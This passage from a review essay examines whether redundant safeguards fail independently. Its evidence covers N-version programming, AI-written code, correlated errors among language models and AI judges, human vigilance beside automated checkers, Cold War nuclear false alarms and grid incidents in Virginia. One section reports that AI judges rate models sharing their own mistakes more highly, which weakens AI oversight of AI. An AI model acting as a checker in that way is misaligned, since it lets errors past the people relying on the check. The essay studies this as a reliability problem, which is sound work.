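Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had measured casual programming rather than their method. Knight and Leveson answered them nearly five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics had objected that the students worked alone on a small problem, without imposed development standards, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In the critics' own experiment, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

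Knight and Leveson replied that the number of identical faults is a poor measure of coincident failures. Many of their own programs had failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. As far as its published papers showed, the UCLA team had not tested for independence. Its specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the programming teams less room to differ.

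The best answer to the critics came from a NASA-led group that included one of them, John Kelly. The group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. By Knight and Leveson's account, the group reached the same conclusion they had.

Voting can still reduce failures even when programs don't fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three, voting, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, that would have been about one. In the NASA experiment, voting in threes cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. Knight and Leveson warned only against relying on the method for extreme reliability. They also pointed out that almost nobody had checked whether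 spending the same money on testing would do more good.

One objection bears on how a grid operator might use several layers. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, thought it wrong to count a failure when most of the programs erred in different ways, because the voter would notice that they disagreed. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe response when the programs disagree. In a Swedish railway system with two programs, a disagreement turned the signals red. A relay has no such safe response, since opening the breaker and leaving it closed can both cause an accident.

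### Programs written by AI

Few organisations could afford many versions of a program in 1986, but AI coding agents, which write and test software from a description, have made them cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification and one million new random inputs. They used five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance test.

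More than half of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the tenfold one of 1986, but the comparison is misleading because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and accounts for about three quarters of the coincidences expected by chance. The 17 Rust programs, which did not include it, had 419 coincident failures against about five expected. Using different languages didn't help much. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

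Most of this came from one geometry test. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than needed to contain them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, which a student could also easily make.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard their results as strong evidence for N-version programming. Letting every possible group of three programs vote cut the average from 387 failures per million to 131. But discarding the worst program would have cut the average to about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. No group failed more than 419 times, but a group could not outvote the circle mistake when two of its programs made it. Voting cut failures threefold in this experiment and about seventeenfold in 1986. The AI-written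 programs had fewer faults overall but shared more of them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, went beyond a single specification and tested twelve language models (AI systems that produce text and code) on 224 contest-style problems. After they discarded programs that failed three basic tests, about 66% of the remaining pairs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, about 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Telling a model to be unconventional made almost no difference.

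The overlap was larger on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted size. On these, about 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. This is a bad sign for protective layers, which exist to handle unusual conditions. If an AI layer's errors overlap most with its backup's in those conditions, a β measured on ordinary days will be too low.

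### Language models that err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. If models had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time, respectively. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

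These figures show that models pick up similar misconceptions, but they are not estimates of β. A layer that decides whether to trip can be wrong about a short circuit only by failing to trip, so two layers that are both wrong always agree. A backup helps only if one layer trips when the other fails to.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older score that comes closer to this. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and err independently, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82% of questions by chance. The score is the share of the remaining distance to 100% that they actually cover:

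(observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

Two such models whose results match on 91% of questions score 0.5. They are both wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. For a yes-or-no decision without confidence levels, it equals the older score.

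When two layers have the same miss rate *m*, this score equals the ordinary correlation ρ between their misses, and it converts directly into the share of one layer's misses that the other repeats:

*s* = *m* + ρ × (1 − *m*)

With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, *s* is 0.55, so the backup catches 45% of what the first layer misses. When layers rarely miss anything, *s* is close to ρ, so ρ plays much the same role as β.

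Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to one another on both of the question sets they used. They also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models that made the same kinds of mistakes as they did, even after allowing for accuracy. One version of Alibaba's Qwen marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a model from Meta as 67% correct, although Meta's was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. If a network operator uses one AI model to approve configuration changes proposed by another, the checker could likewise approve errors it would have made itself.

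Several experiments from 2026 measured these correlations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the strongest judges made fewer mistakes than smaller open models at picking the better of two answers, but they shared a larger fraction of their mistakes. The correlation between judges from different companies averaged 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models, so choosing a second judge from another company would have gained almost nothing. Judges with a correlation of 0.42 and a miss rate of 10% would have an *s* of about 0.48. Pairing a strong judge with a weaker one from another group reduced the overlap.

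Pairwise correlations can also understate the chance that all systems fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all answered 16 of 480 questions (3.3%) wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlation of 0.46 predicted 0.11%. On a harder set, all 15 failed on 3% of questions, six times the prediction. The counts are small, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once. But the pattern would be expected if nearly every model gets the same few questions wrong, in which case even a second version adds little.

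Averaging across models doesn't fix numerical estimates either. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities, and their average errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme cases. An audit of the answer key suggested that faulty labels were not the main cause. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than other models, so choosing models from different suppliers may not make their errors more independent.

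### Whether better models are more alike

Kim, Goel and the test of judges suggest that errors become more alike as models improve, but in the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, weaker models tended to fail together and stronger ones had more distinctive failures. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the two best models, Claude and Gemini, across 62 tasks, whereas the weaker models it compared had an average correlation of 0.90. The 0.12 figure comes from a single pair of models, and the study measured how far answers deviated from a target, which isn't the same as being wrong.

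The results may disagree because the tasks differ. Weak models may fail together when they write code because they miss the same obvious cases. On multiple-choice tests, strong models get the easy questions right, and the remaining questions may mislead all of them. Neither explanation has much evidence yet. The safer assumption for a grid operator is that a better model will make fewer errors, but that its improvement doesn't show whether the remaining errors overlap with another layer's.

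A related problem arises when only one of the two layers improves. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) examined this in a simulated car driven by a trained controller, with a separate monitor that could trigger emergency braking. Suppose the controller makes 100 dangerous errors in some period and the monitor catches 90, so ten get through. More training removes 85 errors, mostly obvious ones, and the monitor catches nine of the remaining 15. It now catches 60% of the errors instead of 90%, but only six get through. If the training also introduces ten new errors that the monitor can't recognise, 16 get through, more than before, even though the controller makes only 25 errors in all.

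The figures here are invented, but in the simulation, improving the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective, and a round of training sometimes made the controller safer on its own but the whole car less safe. Knight and Leveson suspected the same kind of selection in their programs, caused by testing rather than training. A utility that measures how many of a trained controller's errors its protection catches would therefore have to measure again after each retraining, even if the protection hasn't changed.

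### People who check with a partner

Psychologists have studied whether people make less effort when they have a backup. They call this effect social loafing, and it is the mechanism behind the shirking Sagan describes.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, built a test that resembles a control room more closely than most. Their 36 participants did three tasks at once, simulating a chemical plant operator's work, and one task was to monitor and cross-check a highly reliable but safety-critical automated process. Some participants worked alone, and the researchers told the others that a second crew member was doing the same monitoring in parallel.

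*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes a version of the experiment with 46 participants and an additional group. Participants who believed they had a partner cross-checked the automation significantly less than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The additional group also had a partner, but expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report it back to them. This group checked more than the partnered participants who did not expect this.

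Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments on whether shirking cancels the advantage of a second monitor and whether individual feedback prevents it. Its subtitle, *Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye*, states the conclusion conditionally. The condition matters because two checkers who have both slackened can still do better than one, as with Sagan's guards.

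These experiments all paired people with other people. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the human partner with a robot. They asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people who worked after the robot.

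Both groups searched nearly all of each board, took their time and reported making a considerable effort. The researchers infer that the people working after the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw, though the experiment didn't measure attention directly. That possibility is worrying for a control room, because a supervisor who checks whether operators open the right screens would notice nothing wrong.

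The person's miss rate slightly more than doubled, from 16% alone (*m*) to 34% with the robot (*m′*). The pair would have done worse than a person working alone only if the robot had missed more than about 47% of defects, and it missed far fewer. So the experiment is good evidence for shirking, but the robot was still well worth having.

The estimates are imprecise because they rest on five missed defects and about 21 people in each group. Another explanation is that people who had seen the robot get most boards right may have sensibly checked less carefully, as a rational checker does in Cheng's model. This would have the same effect on the number of missed defects as shirking, but it needs a different remedy. Individual feedback might help someone who is shirking, whereas someone who trusts the robot too much needs to see its error rate.

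### A mediocre checker beside a person

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes the most direct case for adding an imperfect AI checker. It responds to a study that tested AI models on laboratory hazards and concluded that they were not safe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of the hazards. Radpour argues that this is the wrong standard, since nobody proposes to leave the laboratory to the model, and a tired researcher who misses hazards would be better off with a second checker, even one that also misses some.

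In Radpour's main example, a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI model spots 70%. Multiplying the two miss rates, 20% and 30%, gives a 6% chance that both miss a hazard. A tired person on a night shift who spots only half of hazards would miss 15% with the same model's help, instead of 50%.

Radpour assumes that these errors are independent without measuring whether they are. The argument for independence is that a language model doesn't get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or come to accept small irregularities after months of routine. This is plausible for lapses of attention but much less convincing for hazards that a person overlooks through ignorance, because the model learned about hazards from what people have written. An unfamiliar kind of grid disturbance could easily be missing from both an operator's experience and a model's training data.

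If the person's misses and the model's had a correlation of 0.42, the figure for AI judges from different companies, about 14% of hazards would get past both. The model would then catch about 32% of what the person misses, instead of the 70% it would catch if their misses were independent. The pair would still do better than the person alone, who misses 20%.

Shirking could also reduce the benefit. If the person's misses doubled, roughly as they did with the robot, and the errors were still independent, the pair would miss 12%, still better than 20%. But if the misses doubled and the model caught only 32% of them, the pair would miss about 27%. On these figures, Radpour's conclusion holds if the errors overlap or the person's misses double, but not if both happen. The numbers come from experiments on quite different tasks, so they show only that an estimate should include both the overlap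 in errors and the increase in the person's misses.

Radpour describes the most dangerous situation as one where human and AI errors become correlated because people defer uncritically to the AI, and calls for tests of how far those errors overlap. But the paper also states, without supporting data, that an AI model used only to advise makes errors that are largely uncorrelated with people's lapses. It also treats a false alarm as mere friction. A false alarm can do much more harm than that when an anomaly detector raises 32 false alarms for each real one, or when an AI layer opens a breaker by itself.

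Evidence on whether human and AI errors differ is mostly indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three language models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. This suggests that a person is a better partner for an AI model than another AI model. But the comparison doesn't include the correlation between a person and a model, which could fall anywhere within a wide range.

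There is better evidence that AI help reduces errors overall, whatever the mechanism. Radpour cites a medical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when clinicians had AI support. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 80,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software scored each scan, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. The procedure with software found 6.1 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.1 for the standard one, and wrongly recalled about the same share of healthy women. Radiologists did 44% less reading. Software therefore replaced the second human checker for most scans in real clinics, with results at least as good.

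Radpour also cites a review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), which is less encouraging than the citation implies. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, which is the relevant comparison for an operator deciding whether to add an advisory AI layer. But they did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. This means that people often reject good advice or accept bad advice, so the multiplication in Radpour's table gives a best case that real teams are unlikely to reach.

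### What a laboratory leaves out

Participants in the robot experiment encountered five missed defects within one session. An operator might wait years for an event that the automatic protection misses, and people are worst at watching during long uneventful periods. But operators also have training, colleagues who will ask questions afterwards and a good reason to care about the outcome. The laboratory results could therefore understate or overstate the loss of vigilance in a control room, so the ratio *m′*/*m* from the robot experiment is at best a starting guess.

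None of these experiments tests overcompensation. The participants could not decide to run the chemical plant harder because a colleague was watching, and the circuit boards did not arrive faster after the robot had proved reliable. Planners and managers take months to make decisions such as loading a line more heavily, usually for several reasons, and that is hard to reproduce in an experiment with students. The experiments on people also did not include a layer that acts on its own, so they don't measure *c*, the accidents that a layer starts.

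Tests of programs and models can refute independence but can't establish it for very reliable layers. Butler and Finelli make this point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, as Downer does about the reliability of airliner parts, and they add that subjective arguments are too weak to replace an experiment. Suppose that two layers each miss one event in 10,000. If they are independent, they will both miss one in 100 million, and a laboratory would have to generate hundreds of millions of realistic events to confirm it. Knight and Leveson's 1986 test was larger than most, with one million inputs that they estimated represented about twenty years of use.

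Even a very large test measures coincident failures only for the mix of inputs the experimenters chose. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, each independent of the others. Grid disturbances come in clusters, because one storm or heat wave can produce dozens of difficult events in an afternoon. If the inputs that defeat both layers are common in such weather, the layers will fail together far more often that afternoon than their average over a million random cases would predict.

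## Nuclear accidents and false alarms in which a safeguard took part

Unlike the experiments, case histories can show a safeguard starting an accident. Sagan took most of his from the American nuclear forces, which added warning systems throughout the Cold War and then added checks on those systems. The safeguards in these histories were aircraft, radars, conventional computers and, in one civilian reactor, pieces of metal. None used machine learning, so the cases apply to AI layers only to the extent that the same mechanisms would operate there.

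### The bomber above Thule

In the late 1950s and 1960s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's long-range bombers and missiles, kept up to 12 nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* describes an additional bomber that circled over Thule Air Base in Greenland to watch the base and its radar, one of the main sources of warning of a Soviet missile attack.

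The radar's reports reached the United States over long communication links. If the reports stopped, commanders would not know whether a Soviet missile had destroyed the base or a link had broken, but the bomber's crew could tell them. In November 1961, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's chronology of false alarms, every link between SAC and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that collected the warnings, went dead at once. SAC lost contact with all three of its early-warning radars, and its crews started their engines. A B-52 flying near Thule then reached the base by radio and confirmed that nobody had attacked it. The links followed supposedly separate routes, but they all passed through one relay station in Colorado, where an overheated motor had caused a common-mode failure.

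On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard the B-52 on the Thule mission. The crew headed for the base's runway but had to bail out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice carrying four hydrogen bombs. One crew member died. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium across the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan asked what would have happened if the aircraft had hit the base, about seven miles away. The radar would have stopped reporting, and the bomber would not have answered when SAC called to find out why. The crew could normally have replied if only the link had broken, so losing both would have looked very much like an attack. American satellites could not yet detect nuclear explosions, and, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* points out, the next evidence might have been warheads exploding over American cities. The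 crash and the contamination are on record, but the false sign of attack is Sagan's inference. His scenario requires the aircraft to hit the base and American leaders to act on the loss of contact instead of waiting.

But an aircraft in trouble near Thule would probably head there, so the inference is less far-fetched than seven miles of ice might suggest. According to Nukestrat, nuclear-armed B-52s made emergency landings at Thule several times in the 1960s. The crew had to stay close to the radar to watch it, which made a crash on it more likely.

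J. Jason Wentworth tells a more dramatic version of the story, in which the falling bomber cut the cable of the base's bomb alarm, a system for reporting nuclear explosions, and SAC believed for a time that a bomb had hit Thule. This version should not count as evidence, because Wentworth heard it from a friend who had worked at the base and had since died, and cites no document that confirms it.

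The day after the crash, SAC ordered nuclear weapons off the bombers on airborne alert. It was still flying a Thule monitoring mission in 1969, without nuclear weapons and on a route outside Greenland's airspace. The crew did not need bombs to monitor the radar, so SAC could keep the check and remove most of the danger it added. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) adds that senior Defense Department officials had been trying to end the armed patrols for several years. Thule is good evidence that a second check can start an accident, but much weaker evidence that the radar should have had no second check, since a safer one was available.

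### Test data that looked like an attack

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force hurriedly pointed radars built for other work towards Cuba, including one at Moorestown, New Jersey. On 28 October 1962, as Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety*, the Moorestown operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. A test tape simulating a launch from Cuba had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators had confused the two. Overlapping radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report were not operating. NORAD learned that the warning was false when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

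Testing is a safeguard, and in this case a test produced the false attack. But the warning got as far as it did because the other radars were missing, which is an argument for more redundancy. Waiting to see whether a bomb goes off is an acceptable way to check a warning of one missile, but it is useless against an attack meant to destroy the bombers and command posts that would respond.

Test data caused a much larger false alarm on 9 November 1979. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes how software that NORAD was using to test its computers put a simulated Soviet attack on the live warning display. The simulated attack also appeared on screens at SAC and the Pentagon's command centre. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

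Robert Gates, later the secretary of defense, writes in his memoirs that a military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and soon called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, so the exact timing may have become more dramatic in the retelling.

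Screens in several places had shown the same attack, but they all displayed the same computer's output, so their agreement did little to confirm it. The satellites and radars were separate sources, and they showed nothing, which was strong evidence against an attack. Similarly, a network operator who sees one anomaly detector's alarm on five dashboards has received only one report.

Press reports at the time blamed a NORAD employee who had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD decided to build a separate facility for testing, away from the operational system. Like taking the bombs off the aircraft at Thule, this removes the hazard by keeping the safeguard but separating it from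 what it could damage.

### The twos of June 1980

NORAD's computers sent a constant stream of routine messages to the other command centres, partly to check that the lines were working. The messages were formatted as missile warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a minicomputer at NORAD began putting 2s in place of some of the zeros, which turned the line checks into false reports of an attack.

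The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, describes what followed. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react. On 3 June the count at SAC jumped quickly to 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screens also showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by the early-warning radars. Six minutes later the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and before long it showed 220 land-based missiles, all listed as having already landed. Officers had called a conference to assess the threat, and they ended it 32 minutes after the first false display.

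According to Brown, the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Their boards displayed radar and satellite readings beside the computer's figures, and the sensors had detected nothing. NORAD's own screens received the data by another route and never showed an attack. The independent sensors therefore exposed the error, as they had in 1979. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that in three of four false alarms in which American, Soviet or Russian forces prepared for nuclear war, officers likewise decided not to respond after space-based sensors showed no attack.

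The alert spread despite the sensors. SAC's policy was to start its bombers' engines even on data it knew to be ambiguous, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy. Pacific Command then launched its airborne command post because other officers had convened the threat conference. One precaution had set off another, although nobody had concluded that an attack was under way. This fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well.

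Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might notice American alerts and respond with their own, which could in turn alarm the Americans. A Pentagon official would not rule it out. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Nobody recorded such a chain of alerts in either year.

NORAD's system had two channels, each with its own minicomputer, but the second could not help until someone noticed that the first was wrong. After 3 June NORAD installed an automatic interrupt to block bad data. It failed to stop the same error on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again during a 17-minute alert. In the notation used earlier, the interrupt had an *s* of 1 the one time it was tested.

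NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, though it lacked some displays that helped officers assess an attack in detail. NORAD also opened permanent voice lines between the command centres so that staff could compare screens immediately. The switch shows the value of diversity in backups, since an identical computer might well have reproduced the fault. Brown's staff later blamed a 46-cent chip and a badly designed message, but Brown had to tell Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

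Sagan thought officials were too quick to blame chips and tapes for weaknesses in how they had designed the command system. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. This too is an inference, though a reasonable one. In the late 1970s the United States adopted an option to launch its missiles while under attack. Bruce Blair, another critic of American nuclear policy, thought this weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. If better warning sensors encouraged planners to adopt the option, it was a case of overcompensation. Planners also had another motive, the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos.

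Officials also worried about how repeated alarms affected people. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one.

### The plates in the Fermi reactor

Fermi 1, a civilian reactor in Michigan, used liquid sodium as its coolant. Late in its design, someone worried that if the core melted, the molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the nuclear reaction. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum 2016), engineers added a cone to spread the molten fuel out and covered the cone with six thin plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

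Two of the plates came loose, and the sodium carried them up against the underside of the core. In June 1966 sensors showed that the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20% to 25% hotter than normal. By August it was 40% to 47% hotter than the sodium leaving other assemblies. The staff thought the sensors might be faulty and moved four assemblies to new positions to check. They restarted the reactor in October with the question unresolved, and on 5 October two assemblies partly melted. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports calculations and experiments indicating that about 97% of the coolant flow through those two assemblies was blocked.

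The plant's own records leave more doubt about how it happened. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, reports that workers removed one loose plate in March 1968 and found the other only in November, after draining the sodium. The second plate's broad, flat surface made it the more likely cause of the blockage, but nobody knew when it had come loose. It was also bent the opposite way from what would be expected if the flow had torn it off its lower screws, which complicates the usual explanation.

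Engineers added the plates in case coolant flow stopped completely, but later concluded that this could not happen. The plates therefore prevented no accidents, so in the inequality any accident they caused was a net loss. Fermi 1 is the clearest of these cases, but it is unusual because most safeguards protect against something that can occur. It resembles Sagan's extra aircraft engine more than a common-mode failure of several layers, because the plates themselves damaged the core they were meant to protect and no other layer broke.

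The other layers ended the accident. The temperature sensors had been right all summer. On 5 October, a radiation monitor sounded and automatically closed the ventilation from the reactor building. Monitors in four other areas were also reading high, which made it hard to blame a faulty instrument again, and the operators shut the reactor down. Lochbaum thinks the designers could have avoided the accident by asking what would happen if a plate broke off. An engineer adding an AI layer to a working control room could easily ask what would happen if that layer failed.

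### Checks that nobody made

Shirking is harder to find in these histories than the dangers of new equipment. Sagan's clearest example of it dates from August 2007, when an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana under the wings of a B-52, thinking they were conventional. The aircraft stood on runways for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. In *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Sagan writes that no one checked the missiles because everyone assumed that someone else would.

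It is on record that several people skipped the check, but their reasons are harder to establish. They may have relied on one another to do it. People who have done a dull check hundreds of times may also stop doing it properly, even when they know that nobody else will do it. The monitoring experiments could separate these explanations by comparing people who had a partner with people who did not. An investigation after the fact can't make that comparison.

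### What near misses can prove

Sagan found close calls by searching the nuclear record for them. Blair (2014) cites a document that Schlosser obtained, which lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. The incidents included 32 serious accidents. Selecting incidents in which a safeguard did harm can establish that *c* is above zero. It cannot show whether a safeguard caused more accidents than it prevented, because a check that works often leaves nothing to investigate. For example, an aircraft near the Thule base settled a false alarm in 1961, and another crashed in 1968. Someone who considered only one of these incidents would be too confident about the value of bombers as a backup.

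Secrecy biases the record the other way, because the Air Force had strong reasons to hide its failures. The public did not learn of the third false alarm of 1980 for decades. The published cases may therefore overstate the share of safeguards that backfire and understate the total number of accidents.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence for the optimists than it looks. If the chance of such a war had been 1% in each of 45 years, the world would still have had a 64% chance of avoiding one. Even at about 6.4% a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been one in twenty. Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, discusses the same difficulty in the official assessments of nuclear weapons, which have little data and must rely on subjective judgement.

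Todd La Porte, who had studied aircraft carriers with the high-reliability school, replied to Sagan's book in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He objected that his group had never claimed good organisation could rule out accidents. Its members, he said, had described organisations that did far better than anyone expected and tried to work out how, and Sagan had recast this work as a rival theory to refute. La Porte has a point, because a long run of close calls without a disaster is roughly what one would expect of a very reliable organisation that still makes mistakes.

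Sagan's answer emphasised politics within organisations. A command that investigates its own errors has reasons to protect its reputation, so it may learn less from a near miss than the high-reliability school hopes. Still, he did not think the nuclear commands were badly run. His book says they performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", in a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. He thought their task was impossible because political leaders wanted weapons that would always work at a moment's notice and never have a serious accident.

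The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 1981 that the Air Force had accepted a NORAD computer system it knew to be deficient in September 1979, two months before the first big false alarm. It blamed the problems mainly on poor planning and management. If that is right, better management might have prevented the alarms, which fits the high-reliability school's view better than Perrow's. In 1985 the GAO found that false warnings were continuing and complained, among other things, that the computers at NORAD's regional centres had too little redundancy.

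Another way to judge these near misses is to count the independent checks that remained when each one ended. In June 1980 there were several, including the satellites, the radars, the officers at NORAD and finally the president. At Moorestown almost the only check left was to wait for the explosion. In Sagan's version of Thule, the radar and the aircraft watching it would have been lost at the same time. The count does not give a probability, but it helps distinguish alarms that looked frightening from those that had nearly run out of checks. By this measure Moorestown was more dangerous than the alarms of 1979 and 1980. It also happened during a real confrontation, which had reduced the checks because the unit that should have told the radar operators about passing satellites had other work for the duration. This gives some support to Sagan's argument that the later alarms could have ended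 worse in a crisis.

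## Investigations of grid incidents in Virginia and Iberia

Recorders on a modern power grid log voltages and switching to the millisecond, so investigators can reconstruct a grid failure far more exactly than they could the nuclear false alarms. Two sets of investigations bear on whether added safeguards cause accidents. One covers data centres in northern Virginia that disconnected from the grid without warning in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the other covers the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. In both places, automatic devices disconnected equipment to protect it, and the disconnections disturbed the grid for everyone else.

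Investigators did not attribute either event to AI. Many of the data centres in Virginia presumably run AI models for their customers, but investigators traced the disconnections to ordinary protection and control settings, such as voltage limits and a counter with a time window.

### Six short circuits and a counter

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Most short circuits on overhead lines are temporary because they come from lightning or a branch that falls clear. Utilities therefore program breakers to reconnect a line automatically after a short wait, which is called reclosing. The breakers at each end of this line were set to reclose three times.

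Since the fault was permanent, every attempt to reconnect the line caused another short circuit. The two ends made their first attempt together and the later ones separately, so there were six short circuits in 82 seconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the line's protection cleared all six properly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds each. (NERC sets the reliability standards for the grids of the United States and Canada.) During each short circuit, the voltage nearby fell to 25% to 40% of normal.

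Data centres protect their servers from such dips with backup power supplies, and each site's response depended on the type of supply. Battery backups took over instantly and returned the servers to the grid once the voltage recovered. Other sites used a heavy flywheel that carries the load while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to reconnect these sites to the grid by hand. Some sites also had a control that counts voltage dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, it switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it manually.

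At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total reduction was about 1,500 MW, more than the output of a typical large nuclear reactor. All of it was data-centre demand, and the utility's own equipment disconnected none of it.

Each device served a sensible purpose and worked as intended. Reclosing prevents long outages after brief faults. The counter's designers presumably reasoned that a supply that dips three times in a minute may soon fail completely, and switching to backup power kept the servers running. But when a utility reclosed its lines this way, every permanent fault would cause three dips in a minute, and the counters responded to this routine sequence as if the supply were failing.

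By NERC's timings, the first three dips came within 16 seconds. If the second round of reclosing had started 45 seconds later and everything after it had kept its spacing, no 60-second period would have contained three dips, and a counter with the typical setting would not have acted. That delay would be a poor remedy, because the margin would have been less than half a second and other sites may use other settings. But the calculation shows that an engineer with both the reclosing times and the counter settings could have found the conflict by hand.

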